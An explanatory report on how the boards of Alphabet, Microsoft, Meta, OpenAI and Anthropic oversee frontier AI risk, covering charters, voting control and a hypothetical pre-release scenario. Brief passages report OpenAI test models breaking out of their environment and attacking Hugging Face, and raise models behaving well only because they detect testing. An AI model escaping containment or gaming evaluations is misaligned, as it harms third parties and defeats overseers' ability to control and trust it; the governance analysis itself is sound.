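# Board Oversight of AI Risk at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

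## What a board can do about a frontier model

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Each company has a board of directors, which holds final legal authority over the business. That authority covers the risk that a model could cause harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into other organisations' computers. How far directors can use this authority varies widely among the companies, mostly because of company law, share structures and committee paperwork.

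### Boards, managers and committees

A company's board chooses the chief executive and oversees the executives, who run the company day to day. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which covers all of the five except Microsoft (a Washington State corporation), a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". At a large company, executives nearly always do the managing, under the board's direction. Directors approve strategy, big acquisitions and senior appointments, and executives decide the rest, which usually includes when to launch a product.

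Microsoft's *Board Committees* defines an independent director as one who is not an executive of the company and has no other relationship with it that would interfere with independent judgment. Seven of Alphabet's ten directors count as independent. The other three are the co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Directors can count as independent even after decades on the board. Two of the seven, the venture capitalists John Doerr and Ram Shriram, have served since the late 1990s. Independence also does not require a director to understand AI.

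Boards delegate some of their work to committees of directors, each with a charter that sets its duties and powers. Under Delaware law, a committee has only the powers that the bylaws or a board resolution give it. These can include nearly all the powers of the full board, but not changing the bylaws or approving matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. So one committee may be able to give orders, while another with a similar name can only review a risk and discuss it with management.

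Directors do this work part-time. Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed US company sends shareholders before a vote. Its Audit Committee met thirteen times, and its Risk and Compliance Committee, formed that October, met once. Robin Washington, who sits on both committees and chairs a third, is also president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce.

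Directors with that kind of schedule know mostly what executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work that creates or reduces it and have the information. They may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Delaware law does little to discourage directors from trusting them, since it protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. That seems reasonable, because directors won't rerun a laboratory's tests themselves, but it also means that a badly misinformed director can still be legally protected, subject to the duty to monitor the company's central risks.

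### Who elects the five boards

Microsoft is the simplest case because it is a conventional listed company with one class of common stock. Its shareholders elect directors by a majority of votes cast, and they elected twelve in 2025.

Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, is also a listed company whose shareholders elect the board every year, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten, and a Class C share has none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 748 million Class B shares, which make up roughly 11% of the voting shares but carry 52.7% of the votes. Arrangements like this produce founder control, meaning that founders can decide shareholder votes regardless of how much of the company they own.

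Meta works the same way, with one founder instead of two. Shareholders elect twelve directors each year, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal listed by the investor network PRI, puts Zuckerberg's voting power at more than 61%, though he holds about 14% of the economic interest.

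OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. As Anthropic explained in 2023, this form gives directors legal room to weigh the public interest, for example when they decide whether to deploy a model, but it does not make them accountable to the public. Directors therefore have good legal cover if they hold back a profitable model. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the public cannot vote them out for releasing a dangerous one.

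OpenAI and Anthropic each put another body above or beside the ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that elects four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they can elect the other three.

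### The five powers

Whether directors can stop a dangerous model comes down to five things:

1. Information: they learn of the danger in time.
2. A written mandate: some document makes the danger their business.
3. The power to halt: they have a formal right to delay or stop a release, as distinct from a right to hear about it or give advice.
4. The power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive.
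5. Security of tenure: nobody who wants the release can easily remove them.

Information comes first because directors cannot use any of the other four on a problem they haven't heard about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop testing, which resumed on July 7 after a server crash and a patch. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. A committee of part-time directors with no known staff of its own is not well placed to discover such failures by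 itself.

Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to management and checks how far directors can trust the risk reports they get. Alphabet's board and committees can hire outside advisers without management's consent, and its Risk and Compliance Committee has full access to the company's records and employees. These rights are useful mainly to a director who already suspects a problem.

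A mandate makes a specific committee responsible for hearing bad news about AI. Without one, AI risk belongs to the whole board, so it has no regular place on the agenda and no particular director has to ask about it. The charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee lists "responsible artificial intelligence" among the subjects on which the committee helps the board oversee policies and risks. A committee with only such a charter can ask good questions for years without delaying a release.

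A board can vote to stop any part of the business, including a model release. But most boards have no rule that makes a release wait for them, and no procedure for stepping in. Without such a rule, the model ships unless directors notice a problem, meet and object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published safety policies, found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of the developers. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

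An order to halt also needs someone to carry it out, so the board's power over the chief executive matters. Shareholders cannot exercise that power for the board. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reports a Delaware case in which the court held that only directors can hire and fire officers. Dismissal is a crude safety measure, though, because it does nothing about a particular model unless the successor takes a different view of it. It may also be reversed. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

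In Delaware, only shareholders can remove directors; the other directors cannot, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Generally, holders of a majority of the votes may remove any director, with or without cause. At Alphabet, Page and Brin can do this if they act together. But when a particular class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Anthropic's Trust depends on this exception, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Directors whom nobody can remove can resist pressure, but they can also neglect the job.

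### Ten days before a release

Suppose a Delaware company with ten directors and eight board meetings a year has a model almost ready to release. An internal test shows that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them with little human help. The company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, requires stronger protections for such a model. The safety team wants six weeks to build them. Management thinks the existing filters are enough and wants to release the model in ten days.

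For the first two or three days, only the people who ran the test know the result. They repeat the test and argue about what the result means. They often built the model too, and Schuett points out that such staff have strong incentives, conscious or not, to play down a worrying result. At this stage, a director could learn of it only in an unusual way, such as from an employee who goes to internal audit or writes to the board.

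Around day four, somebody writes a summary for the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group does this, and the chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* In the summary, "can break into widely used software" may become "elevated capability, mitigated". If company policy requires the underlying report to go to the directors at the same time, they have about six days left. Otherwise, they depend on a board meeting falling within the ten-day window, which happens only about one time in five when eight meetings are spread evenly over a year.

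If a director does hear on day six, the quickest formal step is a written resolution without a meeting. But that requires every director's consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block it by not signing. A meeting is better, and directors can hold it by telephone. Unless the company's own rules set a higher bar, six of the ten directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so as few as four could vote to delay the model. A committee could delay it with fewer votes if its charter gives it that power; otherwise it can only urge the full board or the chief executive to act.

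Directors may not need a vote to delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data and a delay had followed. With ten days left, a request for one more test can make management miss its launch date, but only if management is willing to wait for the answer.

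If, on day eight or nine, the chief executive refuses to delay the release, the directors must decide whether they are prepared to dismiss the chief executive over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, while a competitor may be about to release something similar. They must also consider how whoever elected them will react. Where founders control the votes, they can back the chief executive and replace the directors who voted for delay. A director who expects that may well do no more than record a strong objection in the minutes.

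If nobody has acted by day ten, the company releases the model. How much the board can still do then depends on how the model was released. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people will have copied them within hours, and the board cannot recall them. The deadline can also come before the launch. In the Hugging Face attack, the models did their damage during testing, before there was any release for a committee to halt.

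## How Alphabet's board divides AI risk among its committees

Alphabet's whole board is responsible for overseeing AI risk, with help from committees that mostly deal with other matters. The company has no AI committee, and the charters of its audit, risk and compensation committees do not mention AI. A shareholder therefore has to work out from those charters and the proxy statement who oversees the risk of a dangerous Google model.

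### Who oversees what

According to Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement, the full board oversees the risks from business strategy, product innovation, policy, major lawsuits, acquisitions and data privacy, including cybersecurity. It delegates oversight of most other risks to four committees of independent directors. Page, Brin and Pichai form a fifth committee, the Executive Committee, which handles administrative matters.

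| Body | Members | Main risks it oversees | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | All ten directors; John Hennessy chairs | Strategy, product innovation, policy, major lawsuits, data privacy and cybersecurity | 8 |
| Audit Committee | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | Finance; operations and infrastructure | 13 |
| Risk and Compliance Committee (RCC) | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with the law | 1 (formed in October) |
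| Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee | Washington (chair), John Doerr, Ram Shriram | Executive pay, incentives and succession | 5 |
| Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | Hennessy (chair), Frances Arnold | Choice of directors, board effectiveness | 4 |
| Executive Committee | Larry Page (chair), Sergey Brin, Sundar Pichai | None | 0 |

In April 2026, the board described how it divides AI oversight when it advised shareholders to reject a proposal to add that oversight to the Audit Committee's charter. The full board oversees AI strategy and risk and discusses them regularly. The RCC considers AI "as needed", when it relates to the company's legal position, policies, reputation or operations. The Audit Committee covers the financial and infrastructure aspects of AI, and the compensation committee oversees AI talent.

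SHARE, the Canadian investor group that led the proposal, points out in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) that the board had not explained this since reorganising its committees the previous October. SHARE also argues that a reply to a shareholder proposal is a poor substitute for a charter, which seems fair. The board could change how it handles AI without amending any document, and shareholders might not find out until somebody filed another proposal. SHARE cites research by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies had given AI oversight to a specific committee, putting Alphabet in the minority.

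Alphabet argues that AI affects almost everything it does, from privacy to competition to child safety. It says broad charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible", and all ten directors have to follow the subject instead of three. This argument has some merit, because if the full board has to make the decision anyway, a warning that goes straight there skips a step. But the full board includes the chief executive, Pichai, and the founders, Page and Brin. On the RCC, a worried director can speak among independent colleagues. At a board meeting, the other three are present until the independent directors meet privately, as they do at each regular meeting.

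The categories also overlap. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and damaged Google's own servers, the problem would fall under the Audit Committee, which oversees infrastructure, the RCC, which oversees operational and legal risks, and the full board, which oversees cybersecurity. At many companies, each body might assume that another was handling it. That is less likely at Alphabet because Ferguson, Chávez and Washington sit on all three.

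The RCC's three directors also made up the old Audit and Compliance Committee, as Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement shows. In October 2025, they gained a second charter and a separate set of meetings. Alphabet agreed to this split to settle a shareholder lawsuit over alleged antitrust violations, so concerns about competition regulation probably shaped the RCC's design more than concerns about frontier models did.

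Directors have limited time to oversee AI. The board and the three committees that Washington sits on met a combined 27 times in 2025, including only one meeting of the RCC, whose charter requires four a year. These directors also have to oversee the accounts of one of the world's largest companies. A separate RCC meeting reserves some time for matters other than quarterly earnings, but the committee has to divide that time among AI, antitrust, privacy and Google's other legal problems.

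The compensation committee could matter more than its small role in the board's explanation suggests. Under Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter*, it sets annual and long-term goals for senior managers, reviews their performance, approves the chief executive's pay and can recover pay under a clawback policy. The committee could make part of Pichai's pay depend on Google meeting its safety commitments. Alphabet's performance stock awards pay out more when its shares do much better than those of other S&P 100 companies, so executives paid this way have a reason to dislike a six-week delay that investors would dislike.

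### What the Risk and Compliance Committee can do

The board adopted the RCC's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, on October 22, 2025. Under the charter, the committee must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. It can ask any director, officer or employee to attend, and managers must give it whatever it reasonably requests. It can investigate matters brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's books, records, facilities and employees. It alone chooses its advisers, and Alphabet pays them.

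If the three directors heard that Google DeepMind had found a dangerous capability while testing an unreleased model, they could question the people who ran the test, read the raw results and pay an outside laboratory to repeat it, and the charter gives no executive a right to refuse.

The committee could not hold the model back on its own. Its charter lets it approve only the terms and fees of its own advisers and changes to Alphabet's Code of Conduct. It can recommend that the board appoint particular risk or compliance executives, but otherwise its job is to review, discuss, monitor and report. If an investigation showed that a model was unsafe, the committee would have to take its findings to the full board and ask for a vote, or persuade management to wait.

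The RCC lacks the right to approve Alphabet's overall compliance programme, which the Audit and Compliance Committee, the committee it partly replaced, had. The RCC monitors the company's efforts to implement such programmes, "as necessary or appropriate", and neither of the 2025 charters includes the right of approval. That right would not by itself have stopped a model launch, but directors could have withheld approval until the programme included, for example, a rule that they see dangerous test results before a release.

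The charter also says the RCC "shall not be responsible for oversight of any risks and compliance matters" that the board or another committee oversees directly. The board has told shareholders that it oversees AI risk itself. Together, these statements could put most AI risk outside the RCC's responsibility, except for whatever "as needed" covers. Alphabet would presumably answer that the board handles AI strategy while the RCC handles the legal and reputational consequences. That division works well enough for a copyright suit, but it is harder to apply to a test showing that a model can break into widely used software, because that result raises strategic, legal and operational problems at once.

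The three directors can still take up the subject, because the charter lets the committee add any topic it thinks it should address. They could put frontier models on every agenda without anyone's approval. The board can also set up a temporary committee for a particular matter. Alphabet does not publish its committees' agendas, so outsiders cannot tell how often the RCC discusses AI or whether it has ever looked at a model before launch.

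### How a warning would reach the directors

The committee's access rights are useful only once someone has told it there is something to examine. Alphabet's formal process starts with management, whose reports to the board include an annual company-wide risk assessment. Directors can learn from an annual assessment that AI models are becoming better at hacking, but it doesn't help them with a particular model that is ten days from release.

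To learn of a problem sooner, the RCC depends on a manager choosing to contact it. Its charter says that managers with authority over risk and compliance "may communicate personally at any time" with the committee. The manager most likely to do so is Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs and chief legal officer. His teams cover responsible AI development as well as legal, risk and compliance matters, so he should hear about serious problems. But the directors would then learn of a possible failure in responsible AI development from the executive who oversees that work.

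Reporting from the RCC to the full board is just as loosely defined. The RCC reports "as necessary or appropriate" or when the board asks, whereas the compensation committee's charter requires regular reports. Neither the RCC's charter nor the Audit Committee's specifies a test result or capability level that directors must be told about, or sets a deadline for telling them. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines dangerous capability levels, but neither charter refers to it.

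Under the charters, this process could still work quickly. In the best case, Walker calls Ferguson the day he sees the result, the RCC meets by telephone the next day, and the board meets the day after that. In the worst case, which also complies with the charters, Walker's staff judge the existing safeguards adequate and the directors read about the model in the news.

An engineer who disagreed with that judgment would have trouble finding a formal way around it. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the board revised the same day it adopted the RCC's, requires a process for confidential and anonymous employee complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing. An employee who thinks the company has misstated its revenue therefore has a protected route to Ferguson's committee. The RCC's charter creates no such route for complaints about rigged safety tests.

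Internal audit could fill some of the gap. Ferguson, as chair of the Audit Committee, must meet separately with the head of internal audit at least once a quarter, and the committee oversees the department's mission, independence and annual plan. Alphabet therefore already has most of what it needs for the kind of audit team that Schuett proposes. The Audit Committee could ask for next year's plan to include checks on Google DeepMind's safety testing without amending a charter. The auditors would need technical staff who understand the tests, and a quarterly meeting would still be too slow for many launches. But the audits would give directors information that does not depend on the people who built the model.

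### The human rights wording that Alphabet removed

Until October 2025, one committee charter named some of the harms that AI could do to people outside the company. The wording followed pressure from investors. *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, a shareholder proposal listed by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, called for a dedicated committee because its backers considered the existing "patchwork" of oversight insufficient. In 2020 the board took the smaller step of renaming the Audit Committee the Audit and Compliance Committee and giving it more to oversee, including competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability, according to the chair's annual letter to shareholders (Alphabet, 2021).

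Some investors soon thought the committee had too much to do. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) quotes a charter that listed ten kinds of risk, from finance to reputation, and questions whether the committee could properly oversee AI, privacy and content as well. Another proposal, Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), asks how the board is resolving tensions between Google's AI Principles and its financial goals, and requests that the committee's charter mention AI explicitly.

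The 2025 reorganisation gave the investors the separate risk committee they wanted, though it took a lawsuit. Most of the old list was reassigned, with privacy and security going to the full board and legal, regulatory and reputational risks going to the RCC. Civil and human rights and sustainability were also on the old list, but neither new charter mentions them. The closest provision is a duty to review risks arising from the company's positions on "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations", which concerns Alphabet's exposure to controversy.

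Alphabet says the full board now oversees human rights risks from AI, along with the rest of AI risk. The scope of oversight has also changed. The RCC covers risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses", which include harm to other people when it is likely to result in a lawsuit, a fine, a legal violation or bad publicity for the company, as it often is. Google has already settled suits alleging that chatbots made by Character.AI, a company whose technology it licensed, harmed minors, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act make more kinds of harm a compliance problem.

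The worst misuse of a frontier model might not cost Alphabet money. If someone used a Google model to plan an attack and investigators never learned of the model's role, the company might face no claim. Under the old charter wording, a director could ask about the victims without first explaining how their injuries would cost the company money. Directors can still ask, but they can no longer cite charter language to support the question.

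The old wording may not have achieved much, though. In February 2025, while the Audit and Compliance Committee still had its human rights duty, Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. SHARE says shareholders are left wondering whether the board knew about the change. If the committee objected, its objection had no visible effect. The loss of the committee's old wording therefore probably matters mainly because a more determined committee could have used it.

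### Ten directors and the technical questions

The board also told shareholders that its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made new charter wording unnecessary. The claim of depth is plausible by the standards of large companies. Page and Brin are computer scientists who built Google. Pichai is an engineer by training and has run Google's products for years. Hennessy won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and founded a chip company. Arnold won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and uses AI to design enzymes. Chávez has a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences, and was chief information officer at Goldman Sachs. Doerr trained as an electrical engineer and Shriram as a mathematician before both became technology investors.

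The remaining two, Ferguson and Washington, come from finance. Ferguson is an economist and lawyer who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and then ran TIAA, a large financial services company. Washington was chief financial officer of the drug company Gilead Sciences before joining Salesforce.

How well this prepares them depends on what they would have to judge. Arnold has spent decades engineering proteins, so she could tell whether a test of how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen had measured anything important. Hennessy and Chávez could follow an argument about whether a model finds software flaws that existing tools can't, or only finds the same flaws faster.

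Other questions are more specific to frontier models. One is whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, since a weak result may only mean that they gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. Directors also have to consider whether a model behaved well because it could tell it was being tested, and whether safeguards that stopped the company's own testers would stop thousands of strangers with more time. None of the ten biographies in the proxy statement mentions work on AI safety or on testing frontier models. Intelligent people without this experience can learn to ask these questions, but they may not recognize a bad answer.

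How Alphabet's board distributes its expertise is a bigger problem than how much it has. Hennessy and Arnold, the two most distinguished scientists among the independent directors, sit on the committee that, under Alphabet's *Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee Charter*, identifies director candidates and develops governance principles. The RCC has Chávez and two finance specialists. Ferguson's background may be more useful than it looks, because a former central banker should be familiar with institutions whose failure hurts people who never dealt with them. Still, if the RCC received a disputed biological test result, the director best able to interpret it would not be on the committee.

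This would be easy to fix. Alphabet opens its committee meetings to all directors, so Arnold could attend RCC meetings whenever biology was on the agenda. The board could also appoint her to the committee at any time, and the committee can hire specialists.

The directors who know Google's AI best, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, are not independent of Google, and that would be harder to change. Alphabet cited their "foundational and visionary perspective" first when it defended the board's expertise, but all three have a great deal of their own reputation and wealth invested in what Google is building. If an independent director wanted a second opinion on Pichai's view of a model, Page and Brin would not be very independent sources.

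### What Google tried and what it turned down

Alphabet's oversight of AI could have been quite different. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, describes the plan as a separate entity that would have Google's money and computing power but keep control of itself. A press report from the time of the sale, quoted in the forum discussion *has someone had a polite word with them*, says DeepMind had pushed for an ethics board that would devise rules for how Google could use the technology.

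The fullest account of that board's powers came five years later, in 2019, when 9to5Google summarised Hodson's article. The summary described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, that DeepMind might create.

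On paper, this went much further than anything in Alphabet's present charters, because the ethics board would have decided what to do with a model, whereas the RCC can investigate one. But the account of the contract relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind declined to disclose who sat on the board. All three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members, in which case the laboratory would largely have been supervising itself. The control also applied only to AGI, so a very dangerous model that fell short of AGI might never have triggered the agreement. Somebody would have had to declare that a model had reached AGI, and companies improve their models in steps, none of which has to look decisive.

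Google deliberately made its next experiment weaker. In March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The announcement gave the council no power to approve or block anything. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Kent Walker (2019), who now oversees responsible AI development, wrote that the council would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition, and that Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

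Google ended its AI ethics council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* attributes the trouble to the inclusion of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove her over her positions on gay and transgender people, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

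*What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives some reason to think the council was not just for show. Google had asked the members to spend the whole first meeting, at least a quarter of the time it expected from them, looking for weaknesses in a proposed policy on face recognition. Outside review of this kind is useful, and it would have happened before Google settled the policy, though Google could still have ignored the findings.

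The council's collapse is weak evidence that Google did not want outside scrutiny, since the row was about one member and Google dropped the whole body to end it. Walker promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, and to some extent Google has. Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement lists partnerships with independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. These firms probably know far more about testing models than the council's members did. But neither the RCC's charter nor the Audit Committee's gives them a regular way to report to the directors, who may see their findings only after management has summarised them.

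DeepMind's bid for independence is much clearer evidence of a choice. Its leaders negotiated with Google for years over a more independent structure. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* The founders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to The Verge's account of the same report. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021.

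Google had a commercial reason to refuse DeepMind independence. It had paid for DeepMind and covered its large losses for seven years, and a nonprofit structure might have left it paying for technology it could not direct. There was also a reasonable objection that an independent DeepMind would have answered to whoever its founders put in charge. Still, Alphabet decided against giving anyone other than its own management and board the final say over its most powerful AI.

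In 2021, after the talks ended, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had wanted such a board in 2013 to limit what Google could do with its technology. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, which ended the prospect of a separate DeepMind.

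## Committee charters that name AI at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta have both written AI into the charter of a board committee, as investors asked Alphabet to do. This makes a few identifiable directors at each company responsible for AI, so shareholders who think those directors have neglected it know whom to vote against. How much the directors must do about AI depends on the wording of the charter, which at both companies covers AI and several other large subjects in one short sentence.

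### Microsoft's public policy committee

At Microsoft, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee covers AI. According to Microsoft's description of the charter, the committee helps the board oversee policies, programmes and related risks concerning environmental sustainability and technology's effects on society and public policy, "including privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence".

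Unlike the charter of Alphabet's RCC, this wording covers harm to the public whether or not the company is also harmed. But the committee deals with policies and programmes, not individual models, so its directors would more naturally ask whether Microsoft's safety framework is strict enough than ask for the test results of a model due out next week.

The managers who lead Microsoft's corporate responsibility work report to Brad Smith, its president, who reports to Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive. The committee "works with management to review" the company's environmental and social policies and performance. If it oversees AI in the same way, the directors mostly hear about responsible AI from the people in charge of it, as they do at Alphabet.

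In 2025 the committee's chair was Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary. Its members included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Emma Walmsley, then chief executive of the drug company GSK, according to the profiles *Reid Hoffman* and *Emma Walmsley* on the financial data site Fintool. Both are about to leave. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the new proxy statement that Hoffman's term ends at the shareholder meeting on December 8, 2026. Walmsley withdrew as a candidate in November, without any disagreement with the company, according to *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hoffman once sat on OpenAI's board, so the committee is losing a director with inside experience of a frontier AI company.

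The full board will shrink to eleven directors, ten of them independent. Bishop also reported that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the Audit Committee, is leaving. In May, Microsoft (2026) appointed Carmine Di Sibio, the former head of the accounting firm EY, to the Audit and Compensation Committees.

Microsoft's board met six times in the 2025 financial year, and the board and its committees held 27 meetings in total, according to Fintool's *Hugh Johnston*. That leaves 21 meetings for four committees. If the public policy committee met quarterly, which seems to be Microsoft's usual pattern, it had four meetings to cover climate, privacy, online safety and AI.

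### Meta's audit and privacy committee

Accounts of Meta's arrangements are often out of date. In April 2026, SHARE cited the charter of Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee as a model for Alphabet, but Meta had disbanded that committee in June 2025 and moved its work to a new Audit & Privacy Committee. Under Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), the new committee oversees "product compliance, including in respect of cybersecurity, generative AI, youth health and well being". The same clause covers general legal compliance and integrity, Meta's term for keeping abuse off its platforms.

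Meta's earlier *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) was broader. It covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", also as part of product compliance. A model that breaks out of a test environment is in development, so the old committee could easily have taken up the incident. Under the new charter, a director would have to argue that an unreleased model is already a product, or that the incident falls under cybersecurity. A sympathetic lawyer could make either argument, but the committee might have to establish its authority before addressing the incident.

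Meta's directors also lost some useful procedures in the change. The old committee had to meet at least once a quarter and could investigate anything within its remit, with full access to company records, facilities and staff. The new charter doesn't give the committee that right to investigate, and it lets the committee decide how often to meet. Alphabet's RCC has the right to investigate, although its charter never mentions AI. A director who had just heard about a dangerous model might well prefer Alphabet's charter to Meta's. The loss is limited, because Delaware law lets any director inspect company records and Meta's committee can still hire advisers at Meta's expense.

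Nancy Killefer, a former senior partner at McKinsey, chairs the committee. The other members, who joined in May 2026, are Peggy Alford, eBay's chief financial officer, and John Arnold, an energy investor and philanthropist. The charter requires members to be financially literate and able to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes, but it does not require knowledge of AI.

Besides generative AI, the committee oversees Meta's accounts, auditors, tax planning, internal audit and privacy programme, and its compliance with European data and competition law. According to Meta, it also oversees content governance and environmental strategy. It met five times between its creation in June 2025 and the end of that year. The two committees it replaced had together met nine times earlier in 2025, over a shorter period, so the merger seems to have left fewer meetings for much the same work.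 A committee that has to review quarterly accounts on a fixed timetable will also tend to put off subjects without a deadline, and the charter sets none for generative AI.

Despite its name, Meta's Risk & Strategy Committee has less to do with dangerous models. Its role under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) is to help the board oversee risk and strategy. Meta lists its main tasks as reviewing strategic priorities, including technology and product development, and advising the board on how to balance growth against risk. Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, chairs it. The other members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Arnold, and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The committee met twice in the second half of 2025.

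In Meta's 2026 proxy statement, lead independent director Robert Kimmitt told shareholders that the full board had overseen AI strategy, including "the development of frontier models". Meta divides AI oversight between its board and committees much as Alphabet does. The committee with AI in its charter checks whether products comply with the rules, and the full board, chaired by Mark Zuckerberg, follows the development of the models.

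### What the verbs require

Charters use a few recurring verbs, and the verb often matters more than the topic it applies to. The table shows what the main verbs require at Microsoft and Meta.

| Verb | Where it applies | What the directors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assist in overseeing | Responsible AI at Microsoft | Follow management's policies and take problems to the full board |
| Oversee | Product compliance at Meta, including generative AI | Stay informed enough to notice a failure; the charter sets no method or timetable for AI |
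| Review | Meta's legal compliance programme, at least once a year | Go through it with management and ask questions |
| Discuss | Meta's financial controls, with management and the outside auditor | Hold the conversation; no decision has to follow |
| Receive | Quarterly privacy briefings at Meta | Hear a report that management has to deliver |
| Approve or reject | Meta's choice of privacy compliance officers and outside privacy assessor | Make a decision, without which management's choice cannot take effect |

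Of the verbs in these charters, only "approve or reject" requires management to wait for the committee. Meta cannot appoint a privacy compliance officer until its committee approves one, but it can release a model on schedule even if the committee never discusses it. Under the other verbs, directors who do little can still say that they have complied, particularly as Meta's charter ends by saying that it is not meant to create "any legally binding obligations" by its own force.

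Meta's committee has much stronger powers over privacy than over AI because of a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Executives choose the employees responsible for the privacy programme, but the committee can reject their choices. Only a majority of the committee can remove these employees, so Zuckerberg cannot do so alone. The same rules apply to the outside assessor who examines the programme. Each quarter, the assessor reports to the committee and then meets the directors without management present. After each two-yearly assessment, management must give the committee a plan to fix any problems the assessor found.

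The order even protects the committee's members. Meta's board cannot appoint or remove one unless a separate committee of independent directors recommends it.

The same arrangement would suit frontier models quite well. Directors would have a say over who runs safety testing, executives alone could not dismiss that person, and an outside laboratory would report its findings to the directors every quarter. The committee still couldn't stop a release, but it would depend much less on management for bad news. The existing arrangement already covers some AI, since the assessor examines how Meta handles personal data and Meta trains models on some of that data. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen, without exposing anybody's personal data, falls under the charter's weaker wording.

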